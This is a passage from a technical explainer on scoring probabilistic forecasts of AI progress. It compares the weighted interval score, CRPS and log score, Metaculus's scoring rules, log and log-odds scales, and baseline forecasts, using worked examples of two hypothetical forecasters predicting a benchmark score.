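The WIS is in the units of the question, here benchmark points. It equals the absolute error when a forecaster gives one value with certainty, so A's 8.0 is the score a forecaster would have received for giving 62 with certainty.

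Bracher and colleagues split the score into interval widths, penalties for overprediction (outcomes below the forecast) and penalties for underprediction (outcomes above it). The median's error is added to the overprediction penalties if the outcome is below the median, and to the underprediction penalties if it is above.

| | Width | Overprediction | Underprediction | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
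| Forecaster A | 3.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Forecaster B | 0.6 | 0 | 11.6 | 12.2 |

A penalty on one question doesn't show that a forecast was flawed. If A's normal distribution were exactly right, A would expect a WIS of about 7.4 on questions like this one, close to the actual 8.0, with 40% from width and 30% from each kind of penalty. Width makes up only 5% of B's score. Over many questions, a large gap between the two penalties suggests bias. A panel that kept forecasting AI progress too slow would have a much larger underprediction penalty than overprediction penalty, which can't be seen from the total score alone.

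Bracher and colleagues used the split to compare two statistical models, KCDE and SARIMA, on one-week-ahead forecasts from the 2016–2017 FluSight Challenge, a US flu forecasting contest. The models' intervals were about equally wide, so KCDE's better average WIS (0.25 percentage points against SARIMA's 0.35) came from smaller penalties. KCDE's 80% intervals contained every outcome and SARIMA's contained 88%, so both sets were somewhat too wide.

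Epidemiologists widely use the weighted interval score (WIS). *EpiFlow* (2026), on forecasting disease from wastewater, calls it the field's de facto standard, and *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) still uses the Forecast Hub's eleven intervals and weights. Researchers have also used it to score AI forecasters. In *Evolving with Open Worlds*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested several AI agents, all built on Qwen3.8-Max, on questions about the next day's news. Their own agent did only slightly better than a simpler agent called ReAct on multiple-choice questions, with 72.3% correct against 70.7%. On numerical questions, their agent's WIS relative to a reference was 0.737 and ReAct's was 0.913 (lower is better).

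Published scores and code do not always use the same definition:

- The 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition used the mean pinball loss, which is half the WIS.
- Bracher and colleagues changed the formula between versions of their preprint. The older one gave the median twice the weight of any other quantile, and it would give A 9.2 and B 12.5.
- *EpiFlow* prints the formula with the labels swapped, so that an outcome below the interval counts as underprediction.

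*Correction* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022) replaced two values in the 2021 paper's worked examples, changing 103.9 to 105.3 and 87.8 to 88.9. Running A and B through the code before scoring real forecasts is a useful check. The code should return 3.0 + 5.0 = 8.0 for A and 0.6 + 11.6 = 12.2 for B.

### Choosing levels and weights

The Forecast Hub asked for 23 quantiles, which is reasonable for a computer model, but people need a shorter list. Zhu and colleagues used the five levels that A and B state, and Murphy and colleagues report that the LEAP survey typically asks for only the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. LEAP pays accuracy prizes based on scoring rules, so the choice of levels also determines what the prizes reward.

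Overconfidence is harder to detect with only three quantile levels. On the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, A's mean pinball loss is 5.8 and B's is 6.7, a difference of 14%. With the 5th and 95th included, B's loss is 53% higher than A's. B's worst mistake was putting the 95th percentile at 60, which a survey that stops at the 75th would miss.

Scores from different sets of levels are also not comparable, because extreme quantiles have small expected losses and lower the average. If A's normal distribution were right, A's expected mean loss would be 39% higher on the three middle levels than on all five. When one source gives five quantiles and another gives three, the scorer should compare them on the levels they share.

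The weights are a second choice, and they must be chosen on grounds other than propriety, since Bracher and colleagues note that the WIS stays proper with any non-negative weights. A plain average of the 50% and 90% interval scores, without the factor $\alpha_k/2$, gives A 45 and B 131. B's score is then 2.9 times A's instead of 1.5 times, because the 90% interval has the larger penalty for a miss and dominates the average. Adding levels has a similar effect. The Forecast Hub's list is evenly spaced from 5% to 95% but also includes 1%, 2.5%, 97.5% and 99%, which puts slightly more weight on the tails than even spacing would.

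*Online Quantile Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2026) describes weighted sums of pinball losses as a much smaller set than all the proper losses for several quantiles. Two scorers who both use proper scores can therefore disagree about who forecast better. The ranking of A over B is fairly secure. If one quantile gets extra weight and the other four stay equal, B scores better only when the 25th percentile counts nearly six times as much as each of the others, the 5th more than 11.5 times as much, or the median more than 22 times as much. When the ranking is closer, the scorer should fix the weights before looking at the outcomes. Equal weights are a sensible default. A reader who mainly fears unexpectedly fast progress has a case for putting more weight on the upper quantiles, but should report the equal-weight score as well.

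### How little the extreme quantiles count

Most worry about AI forecasts concerns surprises, but a score averaged over quantiles depends little on how well a forecaster allows for them. If A's normal distribution were right, the 5th and 95th percentiles would together contribute only 17% of A's expected score, though they are two of the five quantiles.

Suppose another forecaster states the same median and quartiles as A but gives 40 and 70 as the 5th and 95th percentiles. This forecaster's 90% intervals would contain only 68% of the outcomes, a calibration failure about as serious as that of the AI models Qin and Andriushchenko tested.

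| Expected score if A's distribution is right | A | Copy with 90% interval 40 to 70 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIS on five quantiles | 7.4 | 7.8 | 5% |
| Interval score, 90% interval only | 62 | 80 | 29% |

Chance differences between questions would easily hide a difference of 5%. The interval score for the 90% interval shows the fault much more clearly, so it is worth reporting separately alongside the WIS. It is noisier, though, because a few large misses make up much of the total.

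These scores don't depend on how a forecast spreads probability beyond its outermost quantiles, and adding more quantile levels would only partly help. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of extremes using continuous ranked probability score distributions* (2019) notes that even when the CRPS scores a full distribution, a forecast with a misspecified tail can score almost as well as the true distribution. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) extends this to every proper score, showing that a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. Judging how well a forecaster handles rare jumps therefore requires counting how often outcomes fall outside the extreme quantiles, which takes hundreds of questions for a 99th percentile.

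### Scoring a single median or interval

Many public predictions about AI consist of one number. If that number is a median, its WIS is the absolute error, which is 15 for A's median and 14 for B's. Comparing medians with each other is fair, and B's scores better. Comparing a lone median's score with the WIS of full forecasts is unfair, because it treats the forecaster who gave only a median as having claimed certainty. For example, A's median alone scores 15, while A's full forecast scores 8.0. When some forecasters in a group gave only medians, the scorer should compare everyone on medians and then score the full forecasts separately.

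The error measure must also match the kind of point forecast being scored. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) showed that the best forecast depends on the measure. Suppose a forecaster thinks a company's revenue is equally likely to be $10 billion, $20 billion or $90 billion. The best forecast under absolute error is the median, $20 billion, and under squared error it is the mean, $40 billion. Under percentage error, which divides the miss by the outcome, it is $10 billion, because the same miss is a larger percentage of a smaller outcome. Bracher and colleagues advise caution with percentage errors for this reason. If a source gives a "best guess" without saying whether it is a mean, a median or something else, the scorer can use absolute error but should say that this treats the guess as a median.

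If a forecaster gives only one interval, a scorer should use the interval score at its stated level and should not treat its midpoint as the median. Scores should be compared only between intervals at the same level, because a forecaster whose beliefs follow a normal distribution expects a score about 15% lower on an 80% interval than on a 90% one. An interval with no stated level can't be scored, because the penalty for a miss depends on the level. For example, B's interval from 50 to 60 would score 210 as a 90% interval and 110 as an 80% one.

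Some sources instead give a probability for a threshold, such as a 30% chance that a benchmark score will exceed 80. A forecast like this needs a score for probabilities, such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and 1 if the event happens or 0 if it does not. The forecast is equivalent to a 70th percentile of 80, but the pinball loss is proper only when the question writer fixes the level and the forecaster chooses the value. Here the question writer fixed the value and the forecaster chose the level $\tau$. The expected pinball loss is then a straight line in $\tau$, so the best strategy is always to state 0% or 100%.

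## Scoring a full distribution with the CRPS or the log score

The Brier score measures the squared error of a forecast probability at one threshold. A cumulative distribution function gives a probability at every threshold, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) integrates the squared error over all of them.

### The CRPS

For a forecast with cumulative distribution function $F$ and an outcome $y$,

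$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}(y \le x)\big)^2\,dx.$$

The indicator is 1 if the outcome was $x$ or lower and 0 otherwise. In the example of forecasters A and B, with linear interpolation between the quantiles, A gave a 62.5% chance that the benchmark score would be 60 or lower, and B gave 95%. The score was 70, so the indicator at 60 is 0, and the squared errors there are 0.39 for A and 0.90 for B. The CRPS integrates this squared error over all thresholds. A lower CRPS is better, and it has the same units as the quantity being forecast.

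If a forecaster names a single value $m$ with certainty, $F$ jumps from 0 to 1 at $m$. The squared error is 1 at every threshold between $m$ and $y$ and 0 elsewhere, so the CRPS is the absolute error $|y - m|$.

The score is proper because the squared error is proper at each threshold. If outcomes really follow the distribution $P$, the expected CRPS is

$$\int P(x)\,(1 - P(x))\,dx + \int \big(F(x) - P(x)\big)^2\,dx.$$

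The forecaster can't affect the left-hand integral, and the right-hand one is zero only when $F$ equals $P$. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) sets out this split and notes that two forecasts whose curves are equally far from the truth in opposite directions have the same expected score. A forecaster who overestimates the pace of AI progress therefore has the same expected CRPS as one who underestimates it equally.

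The CRPS also equals twice the pinball loss, integrated over all quantile levels. Start with the thresholds below the outcome, where the squared error is $F(x)^2$. Since $F(x)^2 = \int_0^{F(x)} 2\tau\,d\tau$, each level $\tau$ contributes $2\tau$ at every threshold $x$ below $y$ where $F(x)$ is at least $\tau$. Those are the thresholds between the quantile $q_\tau$ and $y$, a stretch of length $y - q_\tau$ if the quantile is below the outcome and of length zero otherwise. The total for level $\tau$ is $2\tau(y - q_\tau)$, which is twice the pinball loss for an outcome above the quantile. The same argument on the thresholds above $y$, with $1-F$ in place of $F$, gives $2(1-\tau)(q_\tau - y)$. Hence

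$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = 2\int_0^1 L_\tau(q_\tau, y)\,d\tau.$$

The WIS averages the same quantity over a few quantile levels, so it approximates this integral. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) credits the threshold form to Matheson and Winkler in 1976 and the quantile form to Laio and Tamea in 2007. When Bracher and colleagues compared 26 flu models on 23 quantiles each, the WIS and the CRPS agreed almost perfectly.

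Gneiting and Raftery give another form, which is handy when the forecast is a set of simulated values:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \mathsf{E}|X - y| - \tfrac12\,\mathsf{E}|X - X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. The score is the average distance of a draw from the outcome, minus half the average distance between two draws. For A these terms are about 18.6 and 9.5, and for B about 15.7 and 3.8 (all four assume the curves drawn below). A random draw from B's forecast is nearer the outcome, but A gets a much larger deduction for having admitted uncertainty.

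### Drawing a curve through five quantiles

Computing a CRPS for A or B requires a complete distribution, but infinitely many distributions fit the same quantiles, as *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) notes. The simplest choice is to join the points with straight lines and extend the ends to the benchmark's limits, 0 and 100. This gives a CRPS of 9.1 for A and 11.8 for B.

| Contribution to the CRPS | A | B |
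|---|---|---|
| Thresholds from 0 to 60 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Thresholds from 60 to 70 | 5.4 | 9.1 |
| Thresholds from 70 to 100 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Total | 9.1 | 11.8 |

Most of B's score comes from the ten points between 60 and 70, where B was at least 95% sure that the outcome would be lower.

The WIS was 8.0 for A and 12.2 for B. These scores differ from the CRPS because the WIS counts each of the five levels as a fifth of the probability scale, though the levels are not evenly spaced. The median covers everything from 37.5% to 62.5%, a quarter of the scale, and the outermost levels each cover less than a fifth. Equal weights make A's score too low because its largest losses are in the middle, and B's too high because its largest loss is at the 95th percentile. *Cluster-Aware Conformal Calibration for Spatio-Temporal Distributional Prediction* (2026), which uses the same five levels, replaces the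 equal weights with trapezoidal ones that follow the spacing. One version for A and B uses the fact that the pinball loss is zero at levels 0 and 1 if the curve runs from 0 to 100, which gives weights of 0.125, 0.225, 0.25, 0.225 and 0.125 and scores of 8.9 and 12.0. A scorer who wants to compare results with a published CRPS can make this improvement with little extra work.

Straight lines are crude, and the alternatives fall into two groups. One fits a standard family of curves to the quantiles. Two quantiles determine a normal distribution, for instance, and A's five are so close to normal that the formula for a normal forecast gives a CRPS of 9.0. But a family with too few parameters can't pass through every point. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined a large survey of AI researchers. Earlier analysts had fitted a gamma distribution,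 which has two parameters, to three points stated by each person. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Adamczewski found that the poor fits barely changed the survey's aggregate. They are still worth avoiding when scoring individuals, because the score would partly reflect the choice of curve.

The other group keeps every stated point. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) draws a smooth rising curve through the quantiles, then adds a tail from a chosen family at each end, using the two outermost quantiles there to set its position and width. The software package *distfromq* does the same and offers normal, lognormal and Cauchy tails (a Cauchy distribution gives far more probability to extreme values than a normal one). The forecast doesn't determine which tail to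 use. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Regional Net-load with Conditional Extremes and Gridded NWP* (2021) accepts extending the curve to the quantity's limits if these are known and the outermost quantile levels are close enough to 0% and 100%. A benchmark score has known limits, but it is doubtful that 5% and 95% are close enough when, as with B, the last 5% of probability has to cover 40 points.

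### The log score

The log score uses the probability density $f$, which is the slope of the cumulative curve, or the probability per point on the axis:

$$\mathrm{LogS}(f, y) = \ln f(y).$$

A higher log score is better. On A's curve, the 20% of probability between 65 and 80 is spread over 15 points, so the density at 70 is 0.20/15 ≈ 0.0133 and the log score is −4.3. On B's curve, 5% is spread over the 40 points from 60 to 100, so the density is 0.00125 and the log score is −6.7. The difference of 2.4 is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two densities, 10.7. Only differences between forecasters' scores are meaningful, because the scores themselves depend on the units. Writing the benchmark score as a fraction of 1 instead of a number out of 100 multiplies every density by 100 and adds 4.6 to both log scores.

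The log score needs the logarithm because, as Gneiting and Raftery show, scoring the density itself is improper. Without the logarithm, a forecaster would score better by concentrating probability on the most likely values than by reporting the full spread of their beliefs.

The table shows B's scores under three assumptions about the tails, with straight lines between the stated quantiles in each case.

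| Assumed tails | B's density at 70 | B's log score | B's CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line to 0 and 100 | 0.00125 | −6.7 | 11.8 |
| Cauchy | 0.00078 | −7.2 | 12.3 |
| Normal | 0.00000000013 | −22.7 | 12.6 |

A's log score stays at −4.3 and A's CRPS stays between 9.0 and 9.1, because 70 lies between two of A's stated quantiles. B's CRPS varies by about 6% and B's log score by 16 units, even though B stated the same five numbers every time. A scorer who assumed that B's last 5% of probability lay between 60 and 65 would have to give B a log score of minus infinity.

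These differences matter when the scores are averaged. If the outcome had been 56, B would have beaten A by 1.6 on the log score. Two such questions would more than make up for B's miss at 70 with the straight tail, but it would take twelve with the normal tail.

### Local and distance-sensitive scores

The log score is local, meaning that it depends only on the forecast's density at the outcome. The CRPS is sensitive to distance, so a forecast scores better for putting probability near the outcome, even if its density at the outcome is low.

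According to Gneiting and Raftery, the statistician José Bernardo argued in 1979 that a scientist's conclusions should be judged only by the probability they give to the immediate neighborhood of the true value. A score that works this way is called local. Bernardo also proved that, under mild conditions, the log score is the only proper local score, up to rescaling and an added term that doesn't depend on the forecast. Atmospheric scientists disagreed with his argument and developed distance-sensitive scores.

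Bracher and colleagues constructed a case in which the log score and the WIS disagree. Forecast F had a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, forecast G had a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27, and the outcome was 190, far above what either suggested. The log score favored F (−9.37, against −9.69 for G) because F's wider distribution gave slightly more probability to 190. The WIS, for which lower is better, favored G (88.9, against 105.3 for F in the corrected figures) because G's quantiles were closer to the outcome. If the forecasts were for hospital beds, a planner who prepared for the 95th percentile would have had 128 beds under G and 118 under F, so G would have been the more useful of two poor forecasts.

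Distance from the forecast also explains why the log score penalizes surprises much more heavily than the CRPS does. For a normal forecast, the log score's penalty grows with the square of the distance between the outcome and the center, measured in standard deviations. Far from the center, the CRPS adds only one point for every point of error, like the absolute error. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) measures how fast each penalty grows as an outlier moves away, and finds an exponent of 2 for the log score and 1 for the CRPS. It also notes that averaging log scores can favor models with larger variances even when those models are worse in most places. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) notes that the CRPS, by contrast, can be too lenient on extreme mistakes.

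In the flu comparison, two related models called FluOutlook scored well on the CRPS but exceptionally poorly on the log score. Their central estimates were accurate, but their tails were too thin. The same three of the 26 models scored best under both rules, so the choice of rule mattered most for forecasters whose estimates were close but overconfident.

### Metaculus's baseline and peer scores

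Metaculus collects a full density from each forecaster on its numerical questions, so it can use the log score without guessing the shape of the tails. Since November 2023 it has published the score in two forms, and its *Scores FAQ* gives the formulas.

The baseline score compares a forecast with a flat distribution over the question's range. Metaculus rescales the range to run from 0 to 1, so that a flat forecast has a density of 1, and computes

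$$\text{baseline score} = 100 \times \frac{\ln f(y) - \ln b}{2}.$$

The constant $b$ is 1 if the outcome cannot fall outside the range, 0.95 if it can fall outside at one end, and 0.9 if it can at both. Metaculus chose the 2 in the denominator so that numerical questions have about the same average score as yes-or-no questions. On a range from 0 to 100, A's density at 70 becomes 1.33 and B's becomes 0.125, so A scores +14 and B −104.

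To prevent infinite penalties, Metaculus adds a floor of 0.01 to every density, which limits the worst possible baseline score to −230. It also caps the density, so the best score is +183. The floor raises B's score from −907 to −230 with the normal tail and leaves it almost unchanged, at about −100, with the straight tail. If the outcome falls outside the range, Metaculus scores only the total probability the forecaster gave to that side, as in a yes-or-no question. The FluSight contest used a cruder fix and replaced any log score below −10 with −10, which Bracher and colleagues note makes the score improper.

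A forecaster's peer score is 100 times the average difference between their log score and each other forecaster's on the same question, so the peer scores on a question add up to zero. The general formula doesn't divide by 2, but Metaculus evidently halves peer scores on numerical questions too, because the limits it lists for them, ±408, are exactly half of what the formula would allow given the floor and the cap. If A and B were the only forecasters, A's peer score would be +118 and B's −118.

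Two further rules affect what a Metaculus score means:

- Metaculus averages scores over the time a question is open, and counts zero for any time before a person's first forecast. A high score can therefore reflect early or frequent updating as well as good judgment. For a fixed date, the "spot" version of each score is the right one to use.
- If a question resolves early, the remaining time also counts as zero. Consider a question on whether an AI system will reach some milestone before 2030. It can resolve yes at any time but no only at the end. Without this rule, a forecaster could gain by stating nearly 100% at the start and a lower number later.

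Metaculus found that people with a handful of lucky forecasts came out on top when it ranked forecasters by average peer score, so it now adds imaginary questions with a score of zero for anyone who has answered fewer than 40. It also considered replacing the log score with a distance-sensitive one. The users it surveyed were split, and Metaculus kept the log score, partly because one of its main aims is to forecast consequential events in the tails.

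### The dispute over AI questions

When Metaculus analyzed its own record on AI, it scored the numerical questions with the CRPS. It rescaled each question's range to run from 0 to 1, which makes the CRPS an average of Brier scores over all thresholds. The Community Prediction, a median of the individual forecasts, scored 0.096. The Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to forecasters with good records and then makes the result more extreme, scored a similar 0.103.

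A reader commented on Metaculus's post that the community looked 13% worse on the log score (0.969 against 0.842) and asked which rule was better. The reader had the direction backwards, because Metaculus's track record page treats higher log scores and lower CRPS values as better. The community was ahead on both scores, but more clearly on the log score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent literature makes lower values better for every rule, while Gneiting and Raftery made higher values better.

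In its reply, Metaculus attributed this mainly to overconfidence. The community forecast was overconfident on the numerical AI questions with the worst scores, and making it more extreme increased the error. On a range from 0 to 1, the CRPS cannot exceed 1, so the extra error hardly affects a CRPS that is already bad, but the log score has no such limit. Metaculus described local scores, such as the log score, as better in theory but probably noisier in practice.

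This came from reading the worst questions in a set of 88, not from a formal test, but simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose outcomes are normally distributed and a forecaster states a normal distribution with the right center but the wrong width.

| Stated width relative to the truth | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Rise in expected CRPS | Fall in expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 42% | 16% | 2.90 |
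| Half | 59% | 8% | 0.81 |
| Double | 99.9% | 16% | 0.32 |
| Triple | nearly 100% | 47% | 0.65 |

The CRPS penalizes forecasts that are half the right width less than forecasts that are twice the right width. A forecaster whose 90% intervals contain 59% of the outcomes has a CRPS only 8% above the best possible. The log score instead penalizes the narrow forecasts two and a half times as much as the wide ones. So a good CRPS on AI questions is weak evidence that the forecasters were not overconfident.

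### Which rule fits stated quantiles

The table above strongly supports using the log score when overconfidence is the main worry. Bracher and colleagues accept that it may be better when a single badly wrong forecast would do great harm. But they reject it for forecasts stated as quantiles, because the scorer has to make strong assumptions about the tails, and outcomes in the tails have the largest effect on the average score. The Forecast Hub's outermost quantiles were 1% and 99%. Even a perfectly calibrated model forecasting more than 50 states and territories would have about one outcome a week beyond them. If the outermost quantiles were 5% and 95%, such a model would have one outcome in ten beyond them, and the log score for that outcome would mostly depend on the tail the scorer chose.

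Benchmark scores cause two more problems for the log score. First, a forecaster may give the same value for two quantiles, such as 100 for both the 75th and the 95th percentile on a benchmark near its ceiling. This puts a lump of probability on a single value, where no density exists, so *distfromq* returns an error. Second, a test with 48 problems has only 49 possible scores, and a forecaster can gain by putting very tall, thin spikes of density on them. Gneiting and Raftery describe a 2005 forecasting competition in which the log score encouraged entrants to do this. Metaculus reduces the gain by limiting the height of a density, and it now scores the probability of each answer on questions with discrete answers. The CRPS has neither problem, because it uses only the cumulative curve.

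For forecasts stated as a few quantiles, the WIS on those quantiles is the best main score because it doesn't require a full distribution. The CRPS suits forecasts given as full distributions, and should be reported with the log score and any floor placed on the density. If one group gave quantiles and another drew full curves, the scorer can read the same quantile levels off the curves and compute the WIS for both. Anyone who wants a log score from five quantiles should compute it with at least two kinds of tail, and should not rank forecasters against each other if their order depends on which tail is used.

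## Choosing a scale, a baseline and a way to average over questions

The pinball loss, the interval score, the WIS and the CRPS are all in the units of the question. A WIS of 8 means eight benchmark points on one question and eight billion dollars on another. Scoring a question on a different scale can also change which forecaster scores better.

Suppose two forecasters predict how many operations a company will use to train its next model. Their medians are $10^{26}$ and $10^{27}$, and the run takes $4 \times 10^{26}$. Measured in operations, the lower median is off by $3 \times 10^{26}$ and the higher one by $6 \times 10^{26}$, so the lower median has half the error. On a log scale, the higher median is closer, because it was too high by a factor of 2.5 while the lower one was too low by a factor of 4. The two scales rank these medians differently for every outcome between $3.2 \times 10^{26}$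 and $5.5 \times 10^{26}$.

Both rankings are legitimate, because someone buying the chips cares about the absolute shortfall, while someone who wants to know how fast AI is scaling cares about the ratio.

### Logarithms for compute, revenue and task length

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, argued for using a log scale to score forecasts of epidemics, which also grow by multiples. Small errors on a log scale are approximately percentage errors. The log error of a forecast made $t$ years ahead is also $t$ times the error in the average annual growth rate.

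Scoring in raw units favors people who expect slow progress, because a forecast that is one doubling too high has twice the raw error of one that is one doubling too low. This matters for AI because Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasters had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months.

Logarithms also keep the largest numbers from dominating an average. An exactly correct normal forecast with standard deviation $\sigma$ has an expected CRPS of $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, and uncertainty usually grows with the size of the quantity, so larger quantities tend to get larger scores. Bosse and colleagues checked this on forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths from the European Forecast Hub. The average WIS grew roughly in proportion to the median forecast raised to a power between 0.83 and 0.89, close to direct proportion.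 After they took logarithms, the expected scores of case forecasts with medians of 10 and 100,000 differed only by a factor of about two.

Changing the scale changed the models' ranking, although the Hub's combined forecast ranked first on both scales. The two scales mostly agreed on individual forecasts, but averages over many forecasts shifted considerably.

Long-range questions can still dominate the average on a log scale. On the XPT's questions about AI spending, a forecaster who misjudged annual growth by the same amount every year would have a log error about eleven times as large for 2050 as for 2024. Dividing each log error by the number of years forecast makes the errors comparable across questions.

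Zero has no logarithm, so a revenue forecast with a 5th percentile of $0 can't be scored on a log scale as it stands. A common solution is to add a small constant to every forecast and outcome. Bosse and colleagues suggest that the constant hardly matters for values more than five times its size, but too small a constant gives tiny quantities too much influence. For example, with a constant of 0.001, the places with the fewest cases received the most weight.

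### Log-odds for benchmark scores

The log-odds scale stretches both ends of a benchmark's range. For a score written as a fraction $p$, the log-odds are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Todd says some early forecasts underestimated the pace of progress because forecasters missed that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as one from 10% to 20%. In log-odds, these rises are 0.71 and 0.81, while a rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.20.

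Near the ceiling, log-odds behave like the logarithm of the error rate. Suppose a benchmark score turns out to be 97%, and two forecasters had medians of 92% and 99%. In percentage points, the second forecaster was closer, missing by 2 rather than 5. But the second forecaster predicted an error rate of 1% when the true rate was 3%, which is too low by a factor of 3, while the first predicted 8%, which is too high by a factor of only 2.7. In log-odds, the first forecaster was slightly closer, with an error of 1.03 rather than 1.12. The log of the error rate would work as well here, but it changes very little at the bottom of the scale, where a rise in score from 2% to 4% only reduces the error rate from 98% to 96%.

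Forecasters A and B forecast in the middle of the scale, where the log-odds curve is nearly a straight line. We can rescore their forecasts by converting every quantile and the outcome to log-odds, which turns the outcome of 70 into 0.847, and then applying the pinball loss as before.

| Level | A in log-odds | A's loss | B in log-odds | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.847 | 0.085 | 0.000 | 0.042 |
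| 25% | −0.201 | 0.262 | 0.160 | 0.172 |
| 50% | 0.201 | 0.323 | 0.241 | 0.303 |
| 75% | 0.619 | 0.171 | 0.323 | 0.393 |
| 95% | 1.386 | 0.027 | 0.405 | 0.420 |
| WIS (twice the mean loss) | | 0.35 | | 0.53 |

B's score is 1.53 times A's, almost the same ratio as in benchmark points (12.2 against 8.0). The choice of scale will rarely change a ranking for scores between about 30 and 80.

Scores of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds. On a test with 48 problems, a scorer can avoid this by adding half a problem to both the solved and unsolved counts, so that a perfect score becomes $\ln(48.5/0.5) = 4.6$. Adding a tenth of a problem would give 6.2, so the scorer should choose the amount before looking at the forecasts. Using log-odds also assumes that the highest attainable score is 100%. It was lower on the old version of FrontierMath, and RE-Bench scores can exceed 1. In such cases, the scorer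 can replace the 1 in $p/(1-p)$ with an estimated ceiling, or use raw points if nobody knows the ceiling.

### What a change of scale leaves alone

A 95% chance that a training run uses at most $10^{27}$ operations is also a 95% chance that the base-10 logarithm of the operation count is at most 27. The same holds for any quantile and any strictly increasing transformation, so a scorer can transform each quantile directly. Coverage does not change, because an outcome inside an interval is still inside it after both are transformed. Means cannot be transformed directly, because the logarithm of an average is generally not the average of the logarithms.

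Switching from raw units to a log scale also leaves differences in log score between forecasters unchanged, provided the scorer transforms the densities properly. The choice of scale does affect forecasts that are combined by averaging quantiles. Averaging the quantiles $10^{26}$ and $10^{27}$ gives $5.5 \times 10^{26}$ in raw units and $3.2 \times 10^{26}$ on a log scale, while averaging probabilities gives the same pooled forecast on either scale.

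A transformed score stays proper as long as the transformation depends only on information that was known when people made their forecasts. For example, dividing by a company's revenue last year is fine, but dividing by the revenue it went on to earn is generally not. Taking logarithms of finished scores also breaks propriety. Bosse and colleagues showed this with outcomes whose logarithms had a standard deviation of 1. Forecasters got the best expected CRPS by stating the true distribution, but they got the best expected logarithm of the CRPS by stating a standard deviation of 0.9, which is overconfident.

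A scorer who chooses the scale after seeing the outcome can determine which forecast scores better, as the training-run example shows. It is safer to publish a scale for each type of question in advance and report scores on the other scale as a check.

### Building baselines that state quantiles

A score of 8 is hard to interpret without a simple rule's score for comparison. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* describes dividing a forecaster's CRPS by a baseline's average absolute error, but this treats the baseline's single number as a certain forecast, which makes the baseline easier to beat. A fairer baseline gives a value for each quantile level that the forecasters predict.

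The standard no-change baseline uses the latest value as its median and bases its spread on past changes. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) used one built from week-to-week changes in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*. *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics*, which forecasts West Nile virus, describes the method in more detail. It collects the past changes, adds the negative of each so that rises and falls are equally likely, takes the quantiles, and cuts off impossible values.

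Suppose the best scores on A and B's benchmark in the last four Januaries were a hypothetical 10%, 20%, 28% and 45%. The three yearly gains in log-odds were 0.81, 0.44 and 0.74. Adding each gain to the log-odds of 45%, and subtracting each from it, gives a baseline for the coming December, if we treat January to December as a full year. The best score can't fall, so we raise every quantile below 45% to 45%.

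The trend baseline assumes that gains continue at their past average. The mean gain is 0.67 and the standard deviation is $s = 0.20$, so the median is 0.46 in log-odds, or 61%. The spread has to cover the variation in next year's gain and also the error in an average taken from only $n = 3$ gains. For a forecast $h$ years ahead, the standard error is

$$s\sqrt{h + h^2/n},$$

which here is 0.23. With so few gains, the multipliers for the quantiles come from Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom: 0.82 for the quartiles and 2.92 for the 5th and 95th percentiles. (A normal distribution would give 0.67 and 1.64.)

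| Baseline | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% | WIS at 70 | A's WIS ÷ baseline's | B's WIS ÷ baseline's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change, stated with certainty | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 25.0 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| No change, with spread | 45 | 45 | 45 | 61 | 64 | 13.0 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Trend | 45 | 57 | 61 | 66 | 76 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

A ratio below 1 means the forecaster beat the baseline. A's forecast scores 68% better than a baseline that puts all its probability on no change, but about 60% worse than the trend baseline.

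Methods that make no assumption about the shape of the distribution need more history than most AI benchmarks have. *Report the Floor* (Manokhin, 2026) uses the last observed value as its forecast and sets the half-width of a 90% interval to the $\lceil 0.9(n+1) \rceil$-th smallest of the sizes of the $n$ past changes. With fewer than nine past changes, the interval is infinitely wide. Where data were plentiful, this simple method did well, beating the published method Conformal Seasonal Pools on 71% of 2,217 series forecast one step ahead.

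But the last-value method's interval had the same width at every horizon, and the method was the weakest in the comparison on longer seasonal forecasts. A forecast for 2030 needs a much wider baseline interval than one for next year, and the formula above gives one.

### When a baseline is too easy or too hard to beat

The choice of baseline can reverse an evaluation's conclusion. *Mind the Baseline* compared ten baselines on data from epidemic forecasting hubs, and the share of influenza models that beat the baseline ranged from 10% to 93% depending on which one was used. No baseline met all the study's criteria.

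For an AI benchmark in active use, the no-change baseline is usually too easy to beat over a year or more. Its error equals the progress made in that time, so anyone who expects substantial progress beats it. It becomes hard to beat once a benchmark is close to saturation. It is also hard to beat on questions about rare events and slow-moving quantities, which helped it outperform individual forecasters in the XPT.

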